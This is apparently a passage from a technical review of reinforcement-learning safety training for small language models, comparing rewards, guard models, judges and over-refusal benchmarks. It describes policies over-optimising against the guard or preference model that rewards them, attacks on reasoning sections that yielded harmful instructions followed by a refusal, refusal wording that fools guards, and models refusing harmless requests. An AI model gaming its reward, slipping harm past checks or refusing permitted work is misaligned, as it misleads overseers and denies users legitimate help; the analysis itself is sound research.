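The table gives results in per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. "Plain GRPO" used a single reward for whether the response was safe. General ability is the average score on five tests.

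| Model | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreak prompts | Reasoning rated safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 32.9 | 56.0 | 11.0 | 45.9 |
| TARS | 99.4 | 87.6 | 26.9 | 46.0 |
| plain GRPO | 93.8 | 93.2 | 26.6 | 44.2 |
| SAVeR² | 99.4 | 98.0 | 30.6 | 47.4 |

SAVeR² did best overall, but not by much. It averaged 82.7 across Sun and colleagues' safety measures, compared with 81.8 for RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran with a single safety reward. At this size, the model's reasoning was still rated safe in only 31% of cases, although 96% of its answers on the same benchmark were safe. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning score was 78%. The gain in general ability is also uncertain, since the rise from 30.0 to 33.3 on AIME means only one more correct answer.

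After a short supervised stage on 100 examples of structured safety reasoning, the small model reached a training reward of 0.75 in 20 steps, compared with 0.42 without this stage. The gap was still 0.17 after 100 steps.

The benefit of the mirrored rewards is harder to judge for small models because Sun and colleagues report over-refusal for only one model, whose safety scores match those of their 7-billion-parameter version. Adding the mirrored rewards lowered that model's average refusal rate on benign prompts across three test sets from 48% to 22%, while its average safety score fell from 99% to 96%. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but the model had refused fewer than 5% of benign prompts before any safety training.

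The 7-billion-parameter model's main safety results also match those of the version without the mirrored rewards. The table's 98% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model may likewise come from a version that refuses many harmless requests. The table does not include such refusals, so it cannot show whether SAVeR² or TARS better balances helpfulness and harmlessness at this size.

### The cost in tokens and attacks on the reasoning

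Reasoning doesn't require another model in memory, but it takes time. The table shows the average length of TARS responses, with *h* at 0.5, on Sorry-Bench, a set of requests that a model might be expected to refuse.

| Type of request | Reasoning (tokens) | Answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| help with crimes | 306 | 249 |
| potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
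| advice that needs a professional | 457 | 609 |

The researchers see the longer reasoning on less clear-cut requests as a sign that the model adapts its effort. The answers get longer too, so part of the increase may reflect how much there is to say. On a phone that generates 20 tokens a second, the user would wait 15 to 23 seconds for the reasoning to finish before the answer began. Harmless requests are also delayed, because TARS opens every response with the marker for reasoning.

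The reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. In one test, an attack aimed at the reasoning often left TARS without a properly closed reasoning section:

| Under this attack | TARS | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning section closed | 69% | 92% |
| Safe when closed | 93% | 83% |
| Safe when not closed | 84% | 79% |

TARS broke format far more often than supervised training but was safer in both cases. With the rows combined, about 90% of responses were safe for TARS and 82% for supervised training. The attack sometimes produced harmful instructions in place of the reasoning, followed by a refusal. The researchers counted these responses as safe because they judged only the text after the closing marker. Under an attack that did not alter the format, TARS closed its reasoning almost every time and was safe in 94% of those cases, compared with 73% for supervised training.

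SEAR should have an advantage when an attacker forces its reasoning to start harmfully, because it was trained to recover from harmful reasoning. Under this attack, its answers had average safety scores of 0.90 and 0.82 on two sets of harmful prompts, while Qwen3-32B, which is about twenty times as large, scored 0.75 and 0.66. This comparison favours SEAR because the Moderation API supplied both these scores and SEAR's training reward. The version with one reward for the whole response was trained with the same API and scored 0.89 and 0.80, so separating the rewards added only 0.01 to 0.02.

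## How the effects change with the size of the model and of the guard

According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, SEAR's 1.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with TARS, so a better training method can make up for a good deal of the difference in size. But the same reward may affect small and large policies differently. Ball and Haupt provide the most direct evidence on this because they trained four policies on the same prompts with the same settings. They also tried three guards on one of these policies.

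### The same rewards at 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

The table shows how each reward changed each starting policy, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The changes for *u* alone come from subtracting rounded scores, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Reward | Score | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* only | helpfulness | +0.25 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
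| | harmfulness | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| *u* + margin | helpfulness | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| | harmfulness | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| margin only | helpfulness | −0.73 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| | harmfulness | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| question-aware | helpfulness | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| | harmfulness | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.13 |

Dropping *u* from the Boundary Guidance reward lowered the smallest policy's helpfulness by 0.86 points. It made practically no difference at 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter policy was slightly more helpful without *u*. The question-aware reward lowered helpfulness by about a quarter of a point at every size.

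This is weak evidence for a rule about size. Only one of the four policies has fewer than 7 billion parameters. It has 0.5 billion, and most of the models that a phone would run fall between those two sizes. The need for a reward model might disappear at 1 billion parameters or at 6 billion. Gemma comes from a different family and was the least harmful policy at the start, so its results reflect more than its size. Ball and Haupt used the same learning rate and LoRA rank for all four policies. Settings that suit a 14-billion-parameter model may be too aggressive for one with half a billion, and milder settings might have prevented the collapse into refusals.

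The measured change in helpfulness also depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the policies trained on the guard's margin alone, helpfulness changed by −0.84, −0.24, −0.20 and +0.15, from the smallest policy to the largest. By these grades, only the largest policy, with 14 billion parameters, became more helpful.

### Which prompts the smallest policy improved on

The smallest policy gains 0.13 overall under Boundary Guidance, but this figure doesn't show a loss. The next table gives the change in helpfulness for each type of prompt, using the reward with both *u* and the margin.

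| Type of prompt | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary requests | −0.18 | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| openly harmful questions | +0.12 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| jailbreak attempts | +0.37 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

The smallest policy got worse at everyday tasks and better at replying to dangerous prompts, while the larger ones mostly did the reverse. The smallest policy's overall score still rose because jailbreak attempts have the largest weight in the average. The score would have fallen if ordinary requests made up more than about 64% of the average instead of 38%, with the other two types in their original proportions. For most people, attacks make up less than a third of their requests to the assistant on their own phone, so Boundary Guidance would probably have made this policy less helpful in normal use.

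The very small model also remained easier to trick with jailbreaks than the 7-billion-parameter policy. Its harmfulness on openly harmful questions fell from 0.35 to 0.05, but on jailbreak attempts it fell only from 0.43 to 0.33, a drop that was not statistically significant. The 7-billion-parameter policy fell from 0.28 to 0.06 on the same jailbreak attempts. A very small model may learn to recognise plainly harmful questions long before it can recognise disguised ones.

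### A reward with four scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, also used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their reward came from RoBERTa-base, an older language model with about 125 million parameters, which they retrained on human ratings. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives four scores from 0 to 1, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. The reward is their average:

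$$
R(x,y) = \tfrac14\big(r_{\text{polite}} + r_{\text{meaningful}} + r_{\text{actionable}} + r_{\text{safe}}\big)
$$

The safety score acts roughly as a guard. Meaningfulness and actionability partly serve the purpose of *u*, since a bare refusal should score poorly on both. Li and colleagues trained the policy on 6,000 adversarial prompts, with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and tested it on another 1,000.

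| Policy | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.79 |

(The averages in the table follow from the four scores. The paper gives 0.54 as the smallest policy's starting average, which does not match them.)

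Larger policies gained less from training, but they also started with higher average scores and had less room to improve. At each size, training closed 28% to 29% of the gap between the starting average and the maximum of 1, so on this measure the small policy improved as much as the large ones. After training, the small policy's safety score was 0.70, slightly above that of the untrained 14-billion-parameter model.

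Li and colleagues' result agrees with Ball and Haupt's finding that a half-billion-parameter policy can improve a lot when its reward includes usefulness. It does not show whether larger policies also need usefulness in the reward, because Li and colleagues never trained on the safety score alone. Their test also had no harmless prompts, so it could not have detected a policy that had started refusing harmless requests, such as those for recipes. The same RoBERTa model supplied both the reward and the final scores. People checked the results only at 7 billion parameters, where three annotators compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred the trained policy 72% of the time and the original 10%.

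Li and colleagues also trained the smallest policy with a reward model that outputs only the combined score. Safety reached 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the policy refused somewhat more often than necessary. They conclude that separate scores keep the objectives in balance, but GRPO receives a single number for each answer in both versions. If both reward models predicted the combined score equally well, training would be the same, so the difference must come from errors in one of the reward models or from chance.

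### Other evidence on small models

*aiXamine* (2026) compares 121 finished models, and its results suggest that size matters most among the smallest ones. The overall score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only about 3 points further by 27 billion. The Gemma and Llama models level off at a similar size. The paper's explanation is that a model needs a minimum capacity to learn complex safety behaviour, and that above this minimum the training method matters more.

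The overall score averages nine areas, including code security and resistance to false claims, so part of the rise may be due to general ability rather than safety. One comparison in the paper supports the point about training more directly. Teaching Llama-3.1-8B to imitate DeepSeek-R1 cut its score on deliberately altered language tasks from 56.9 to 2.6, a far bigger change than any step in model size produced.

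Over-refusal depends even less clearly on size. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures how much more often models refuse sensitive questions about different countries than harmless questions. Across 17 models with safety training, the rank correlation between this difference and size was 0.17, which could easily be due to chance, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size. The training stage had a visible effect in two model families, where the difference grew after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

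Larger models also refuse harmless requests when their safety training is too indiscriminate. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares safety methods on reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and counts needless refusals on 500 everyday requests. One existing method, R2D, often achieved its high refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing many more of the everyday ones. The paper's own method did better on every model but still caused some needless refusals.

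Safety is also harder to measure in small models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used a guard to score the harmfulness of answers from fine-tuned Llama models, and a second classifier to score whether the answers complied with the request. The two scores agreed less on smaller models. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the harmfulness score often fell over five rounds of training while the compliance score rose. The paper's tentative explanation is that small models write less coherent answers, which the classifiers misjudge. If so, the scores of a half-billion-parameter policy are probably less reliable than those of a larger one.

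### What researchers found about size in 2022

The idea that safety training works differently on small models goes back to two studies at Anthropic. In one of them, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke harmful responses from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the larger ones were harder to provoke. Size made little difference for models with no safety measures or with only a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

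Model size also made little difference when the system generated 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model (a reward model trained on human comparisons) rated least harmful. This method resisted attacks best at every size, although its answers tended to be evasive. A small model can therefore resist attacks well if a second model selects its answers. Ganguli and colleagues always paired a policy with a preference model of the same size, so the benefit of size in the reinforcement learning runs may come partly from the larger preference model.

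Bai and colleagues separated the effect of policy size from that of preference model size. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, first against a 52-billion-parameter preference model and then against preference models the same size as the policies. To detect over-optimisation, they split the comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They used one to supply the reward and the other to check whether the gains were real.

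The two preference models' scores agreed early in training but diverged later, as the policy became fitted to the model that rewarded it. Larger preference models were more robust. Training against small ones eventually produced policies to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave low scores. Small policies were also less stable in training, so some runs ended early. Bai and colleagues suspected that their data suited small policies poorly, but policies less than a fiftieth the size of the largest still improved.

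They warned that experiments on small models alone could mislead anyone who applied the results to large ones. Applying results from large models to small ones could be just as misleading, and most of the success with guard-only rewards comes from policies with at least 7 billion parameters.

### Three guards for one 7-billion-parameter policy

A guard that supplies a reward can fail in the same way as a preference model. Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B on the margin alone, replacing Llama Guard 2 with two smaller guards. Google's ShieldGemma-2B has 2 billion parameters, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-HAP-125m has 125 million and detects toxic language in English.

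| Guard | Helpfulness | Change | Harmfulness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 2.72 → 2.75 | +0.03 | 0.19 → 0.03 | −0.17 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 2.99 → 2.10 | −0.89 | 0.46 → 0.11 | −0.35 |
| Granite-Guardian-HAP (125M) | 3.02 → 2.71 | −0.31 | 0.50 → 0.14 | −0.37 |

All three rows start with the same policy. The starting scores differ because each guard also acts as the filter, and the smaller guards let more answers through. Before any training, this raises helpfulness by about 0.3 but more than doubles harmfulness.

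Ball and Haupt note that the smaller guards reduced harmfulness by more than Llama Guard 2 did, but they had much more harm to remove and still left three to five times as much as Llama Guard 2. The loss of helpfulness is the bigger problem. With ShieldGemma, the policy's helpfulness fell from nearly 3 to about 2 on the four-point scale, which Ball and Haupt compare to the collapse of their smallest policy under the same reward.

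They suggest that these guards were too small relative to the policy and that Boundary Guidance needs a guard of some minimum strength. But size alone cannot be the reason, because the guard with 125 million parameters reduced helpfulness by about a third as much as the one with 2 billion. The half-billion-parameter policy also collapsed, even though its guard was sixteen times as large.

Differences in what each guard detects may partly explain this. A detector of toxic language should give a low *t* to any polite answer, whether it helps or refuses, so a reward based on it puts less pressure on the policy to refuse. The large drop in harmfulness is harder to explain, since politely worded instructions for a crime should also get a low *t*. Ball and Haupt do not break these results down by type of prompt.

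In one run, training with a small guard did about as well as adding a filter 64 times its size, which matters for small devices. After training with the 125-million-parameter guard, the system scored 2.71 for helpfulness and 0.14 for harmfulness. The untrained policy, filtered by Llama Guard 2, scored 2.72 and 0.19.

### Guard accuracy from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters

A small guard can be accurate if its training is good. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards on seven sets of English answers, using the F1 score:

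| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 62.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 65.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 70.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 8B | 78.1 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 82.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 83.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 83.9 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 16 points higher than a ShieldGemma model 45 times its size, and the 8 billion parameter Qwen3Guard scores 2 points higher still. These scores use the better mode for each dataset. With strict mode throughout, the Qwen3Guard average is 81.6 at 0.6 billion parameters and 83.6 at both 4 and 8 billion. Size also barely affects the detection of refusals, which matters for rewards that penalise them. On one test set, the smallest guard found 97% of refusals and the largest 99%.

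Guards need more capacity for languages other than English. On prompts in about 40 languages, the average F1 rises from 74.8 at 0.6 billion parameters to 81.6 at 4 billion and 85.0 at 8 billion. An English-only assistant can therefore use a much smaller guard than a multilingual assistant can.

These figures suggest that a guard's quality matters more than its size, and they may help explain why ShieldGemma did so badly as a reward, although the comparison does not include its 2-billion-parameter version. But a guard that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may be less accurate on the answers of a policy that trains against it. Bai and colleagues found that small preference models failed sooner in this kind of training, and Feng and colleagues found that the smaller guard in each family was usually easier to mislead with a refusal sentence. The 2-point gap could therefore be wider in training.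 Training the same policy with the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard would show whether it is, because the two guards share their data and rules.

Even an accurate guard does not make a guard-only reward safe to use, as the blanket refusals of Qwen3-4B showed.

### An 8-billion-parameter guard for a half-billion-parameter policy

The memory needed for a model's weights is easy to estimate:

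$$
\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \text{parameters in billions} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}
$$

A policy with half a billion parameters takes up 0.25 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. The table shows how much memory each guard would add, excluding the working memory that every model also needs.

| Models on the phone | Total parameters | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy alone | 0.5B | 0.25 GB |
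| with a 125M guard | 0.63B | 0.31 GB |
| with a 0.6B guard | 1.1B | 0.55 GB |
| with an 8B guard | 8.5B | 4.25 GB |

The 8-billion-parameter guard would multiply the memory by 17 and increase computation even more. If the guard reads a 100-token prompt, a 200-token answer and 300 tokens of instructions, it needs about 32 times as much computation as the policy, because computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The guard would take less than 32 times as long, though, because it can process all the text it reads in parallel, whereas the policy writes one token at a time.

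A phone with 4.25 gigabytes to spare could hold a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 0.6-billion-parameter guard in about 3.8 gigabytes, which would be a better use of the memory than pairing a half-billion-parameter policy with a guard sixteen times its size. In Ball and Haupt's test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.55 for helpfulness on ordinary requests before any fine-tuning, while the half-billion-parameter version scored 3.14 before Boundary Guidance and 2.96 after it. The larger policy would write more slowly, but it would still be hard to justify the smaller policy with its much larger guard.

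If the developer uses the large guard only during training, they pay for it once and the phone needs no extra memory. Ganguli and colleagues described the same trade-off in 2022. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training and little afterwards, whereas choosing among 16 answers takes little compute in advance and a lot for every reply.

Without the filter, the user loses protection that can be considerable. The untrained 7-billion-parameter policy had a harmfulness score of 0.19 behind Llama Guard 2 and 0.50 behind the weakest filter. With no filter, its score would presumably have been at least 0.50. Training may have taught the policies to avoid much of what the filter caught, but Ball and Haupt did not grade any trained policy without its filter. Doing so would only require sending the unfiltered answers to the judge. Until someone does this, a developer who plans to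 ship the policy alone has reason to prefer a reward that never favours an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt, such as the one in TARS or the hybrid reward for Qwen3-4B.

A compromise is to train with a large guard on a server and put a small one on the phone. One version of Qwen3Guard classifies each token as the policy writes it, so the phone can stop a harmful answer early. This version comes in a 0.6-billion-parameter size, and the Qwen team reports only a modest loss of accuracy compared with the version that reads complete answers. In *SLM as Guardian*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2024) train one small model both to detect harmful queries and to write the safe reply, so the main model doesn't have to handle those queries.

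Training a policy with one guard and using a smaller one on the phone is risky, because the policy may write answers that the smaller guard misjudges. Boundary Guidance increases this risk, because the smaller guard may miss some of the blatantly unsafe answers that the training encouraged.

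## What the helpfulness and harmfulness scores measure

Every score for Boundary Guidance is an average of grades, so it depends on the test prompts, the grading rules and the judge. A different mix of prompts or a different judge can turn some of the reported gains in helpfulness into losses.

### The mix of test prompts

With both *u* and the margin in its reward, the smallest policy gained 0.13 in helpfulness overall while getting worse at ordinary requests. The overall figure weights the changes for ordinary requests, openly harmful questions and jailbreak attempts by their numbers in the training set:

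$$
\frac{3000(-0.18) + 880(+0.12) + 4000(+0.37)}{7880} = +0.13
$$

Jailbreak attempts alone contribute +0.19. Now let *b* be the share of ordinary requests, and keep the other two types in the ratio 880 to 4,000. Their average change is then +0.325, and the overall change is

$$
\Delta(b) = -0.18\,b + 0.325\,(1-b),
$$

which reaches zero at *b* = 0.64, the break-even share mentioned earlier. The table applies the same calculation to all four policies.

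| Policy | Change in helpfulness with 38% ordinary requests (as tested) | With 90% ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.05 | +0.02 |

The larger policies do better in the second column because they improved slightly on ordinary requests and lost helpfulness mainly on openly harmful questions. The 14-billion-parameter policy's improvement of 0.02 on ordinary requests was not statistically significant. Ball and Haupt conclude that the benefits are particularly pronounced for smaller models, but for helpfulness this conclusion depends on a test in which half the prompts are attacks.

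The paper also states that Pareto improvements hold for ordinary requests and jailbreak attempts but not for openly harmful questions. This is fairly accurate for the 7- and 9-billion-parameter policies, but for the smallest policy it is accurate only on jailbreak attempts.

The fall in harmfulness is more robust, because harmfulness fell or stayed level for every policy on all three types of prompt. No mix of the three would produce a rise, although two of the reductions on jailbreak attempts were not statistically significant. The mix does affect the size of the reduction. If 90% of prompts were ordinary requests, the smallest policy's harmfulness would fall from about 0.06 to 0.03, instead of from 0.27 to 0.17.

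### Low marks for correct refusals

On openly harmful questions, the three larger policies lost between 0.18 and 0.33 points of helpfulness. Part of this loss was presumably harmful assistance that the policies were meant to withhold. The judge had to grade helpfulness without considering safety, so detailed instructions for a crime could earn a 4 if they got past the filter, while a bare refusal earned a 1. On the same questions, harmfulness fell from 0.42 to 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and from 0.33 to 0.07 for the largest.

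The grading scales come from Yuan and colleagues, who use them differently. They average helpfulness only over safe answers and report it separately for benign prompts, malicious prompts and "dual-use" prompts, meaning those whose purpose is unclear. Suppose that before training, half of a policy's answers to harmful questions are dangerous instructions that score 4 for helpfulness and half are refusals with an explanation that score 2, and that after training all of them are such refusals. If the filter had missed the dangerous answers, Ball and Haupt's average would fall from 3 to 2, whereas Yuan and colleagues' average would stay at 2.

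Averaging helpfulness over only the safe answers can also mislead, because a policy that gave one excellent safe answer and nine dangerous ones would get a perfect score. The average is useful only alongside the share of safe answers.

A correct refusal can score above 1 if it includes safety advice or useful alternatives. After training, the larger policies averaged between 2.39 and 2.69 on openly harmful questions, so many of their answers must have been more than bare refusals. Some of the loss in helpfulness may still be real, such as if a policy stopped suggesting legal alternatives. Ball and Haupt could separate the two effects by averaging their existing helpfulness grades over safe answers only.

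Yuan and colleagues also report how severe the unsafe answers are, which an average harmfulness score does not show. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from OpenAI's o3 posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5. Two models with the same share of unsafe answers could differ this much in how harmful those answers are.

### A second judge

Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the policies trained on the margin alone, including their harmfulness, and also scored the starting policies. Each cell of the table gives GPT-4.1's figure first and Gemini's second.

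| Policy | Helpfulness before training | Change | Harmfulness before training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 2.37 | −0.73 / −0.84 | 0.27 / 0.85 | −0.25 / −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 3.03 | +0.03 / −0.24 | 0.19 / 0.47 | −0.17 / −0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 2.96 | +0.04 / −0.20 | 0.07 / 0.25 | −0.05 / −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 2.22 | +0.04 / +0.15 | 0.14 / 0.12 | −0.09 / −0.04 |

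Harmfulness scores fell after training in every case under both judges. For the 7- and 9-billion-parameter policies, helpfulness scores rose very slightly under GPT-4.1 but clearly fell under Gemini. The Gemini results for these two policies therefore contradict the claim that guard-only training improves both measures. Only the 14-billion-parameter policy improved on both measures under both judges.

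Gemini rated the three smaller starting policies 0.24 to 0.33 points more helpful than GPT-4.1 did, but rated the largest one 0.55 points less helpful. By Gemini's grades, the 14-billion-parameter model started out less helpful than the half-billion-parameter one, which is hard to believe. Ball and Haupt do not explain this. If the grading of that starting policy went wrong, the gain of 0.15 could be an artefact.

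Gemini did not grade the policies trained with both *u* and the margin. In the guard-only test, changing the judge shifted the measured change in helpfulness by 0.11 to 0.27 points. The main experiment's changes for the three larger policies were all 0.05 points or less, so a second judge could easily reverse them. The smallest policy's gain of 0.13 might stay positive, but only barely.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

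Ball and Haupt's ordinary requests are a weak test of over-refusal because few of them sound dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench are designed to test for it. XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process. It also has 200 harmful prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so a model that reacts only to the alarming words will treat the two sets alike.

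OR-Bench has 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them to be harmless while still sounding harmful, and several models then checked the results. Researchers often use a "hard" subset of roughly 1,000 prompts that several strong models refused. OR-Bench also has 600 prompts that are meant to be harmful, to expose models that answer everything. In both tests, the main results are the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmful ones that it answers, so a useless answer to a harmless prompt counts as a success.

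The labels in OR-Bench's hard subset are unreliable. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge a sample of prompts from both tests, together with answers from five models. The volunteers considered about half of the OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless to be harmful. This makes a large difference to the scores. Gemma-2-9B refused roughly three-quarters of those prompts, but only 32% of the prompts were both refused by the model and judged harmless by the volunteers.

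The volunteers' own verdicts are debatable. Nearly all the volunteers objected to a question about how to express controversial opinions online without detection, which a dissident might have good reason to ask. They split evenly over a question about how to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

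Experts also found many wrong labels. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts relabel 150 prompts from the hard subset, which is supposed to be harmless, and 150 from the harmful set. Of the prompts the experts considered harmful, 28% came from the hard subset, which works out at 56 of its 150 sampled prompts. A model that refused exactly the prompts the experts considered harmful would therefore get an over-refusal rate of 37% on the hard-subset sample.

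Zhou and colleagues blame the last step of OR-Bench's filtering, which relied on answers from a single model, Mistral-7B. If that model gave a cautious answer to a harmful prompt, the prompt could pass as harmless. One prompt that stayed in the hard subset is a request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent, and in each the researchers promote their own replacement for the older tests. Zhou and colleagues also criticise the test prompts generated with ORFuzz, almost half of which are instructions to repeat a sentence that is often openly malicious.

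Wrong labels do more damage in training than in testing. TARS treats its OR-Bench prompts as harmless and scores the answers only for helpfulness, so training can reward a harmful answer to a mislabelled prompt. The problem is probably smaller outside the hard subset, which was selected for prompts that several strong models refuse and so includes more that should be refused.

XSTest's labels are more reliable than those of OR-Bench's hard subset. On average, 17% of the volunteers considered a given XSTest prompt labelled harmless to be harmful, compared with 53% for the OR-Bench subset. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disagreements over XSTest to ambiguous prompts and overcautious judges, and reports no systematic mislabelling.

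XSTest's weakness is that it is easy for many models, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that its prompts may no longer challenge the best ones. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the harmless prompts and Gemma-2-9B refused 5.6%. But judging by these percentages, the sample appears to have had only 18 harmless prompts. A model that refused 15% of all such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of 18.

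Although XSTest is easy for these two models, it can still reveal whether training made them refuse more harmless prompts. Boundary Guidance started from the same two models, so its training would be the likely cause of any increase. XSTest could hardly show an improvement, because the models already refused so few of its harmless prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also have a method for finding the words that cause a refusal. Their program deletes parts of a refused prompt and resubmits the rest, until deleting any remaining part would end the refusal. The question about the Python process is reduced to "kill", and the model answers the question when "terminate" replaces that word. For a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, such rewording ended 83% of the unnecessary refusals on XSTest and 57% on OR-Bench. This is good evidence that the small model often reacted to wording, though some of the newly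 answered OR-Bench prompts were probably harmful.

In these tests, identifying refusals is easier than judging whether prompts are harmful. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard agreed with the experts' majority on whether 394 of 400 responses were refusals, but it classified 75% of the harmless relabelled prompts as unsafe. A developer could use this guard to count refusals, but it is too inaccurate to decide which of these borderline prompts should be refused.

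### Grading with the guard used in training

Training against a guard reinforces the answers it scores as safe, including harmful answers it scores wrongly. If the same guard then measures safety, those harmful answers count as safe. This may partly explain why Peng and colleagues' cost model rated their trained policies safer than GPT-4 did.

Ball and Haupt avoid the worst of this problem because GPT-4.1 grades the answers that pass the filter, but it does not grade the blocked ones. A good answer that the guard wrongly blocks therefore gets the same scores as dangerous instructions that it rightly blocks. The finding that *t* moved towards the extremes also relies on the guard used in training, so it confirms only that training raised this part of the reward.

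The Qwen team tested Qwen3-4B's safety with WildGuard and Qwen3-235B instead of the guard used in training, although the training-progress graphs in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* do use the training guard. Testing with WildGuard only partly avoids the training guard's errors, because guards can share weaknesses. Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording could mislead both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, so an answer that apologises and then gives harmful instructions might pass in both training and testing.

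Qwen3-235B is not fully independent either. The Qwen team used a version of it to help label Qwen3Guard's training data, so the guard may have inherited some of its errors. Still, the two evaluators' safety rates for the hybrid policy in non-thinking mode differ by almost 12 percentage points. If both rates cover all 2,210 test prompts, the evaluators' verdicts differ on at least 250 answers.

People could read a sample of those answers, as reviewers did for Yuan and colleagues with 2,000 prompts. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They also chose the answer that better balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm, which can't be determined from the average helpfulness and harmfulness scores alone.

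### Single training runs and 96-token answers

Ball and Haupt trained each version of each policy once, and results can vary between runs, as they did for SEAR. Nobody knows how often the half-billion-parameter policy would collapse under the guard-only reward, or whether the margin would help Gemma again. ShieldGemma did worse as a training guard than a toxicity detector one-sixteenth its size, but that could also be partly due to chance.

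Ball and Haupt limited training answers to 96 tokens but do not report the limit they used in testing. TARS answers to sensitive requests averaged between 165 and 609 tokens, so training with a 96-token limit would have rewarded only their openings. If the test limit was also 96, the judge saw few complete answers to demanding requests, and any harmful detail past that point went ungraded. If it was higher, the scores partly reflect text that training never rewarded directly.

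In either case, it is unclear whether a policy that opens with a warning stays safe for the rest of a long answer. Mishra and colleagues' classifiers achieved most of their full-answer accuracy from the first 30% of an answer, which is some reassurance. But they did not test policies trained only on openings, which might learn to begin safely without staying safe.
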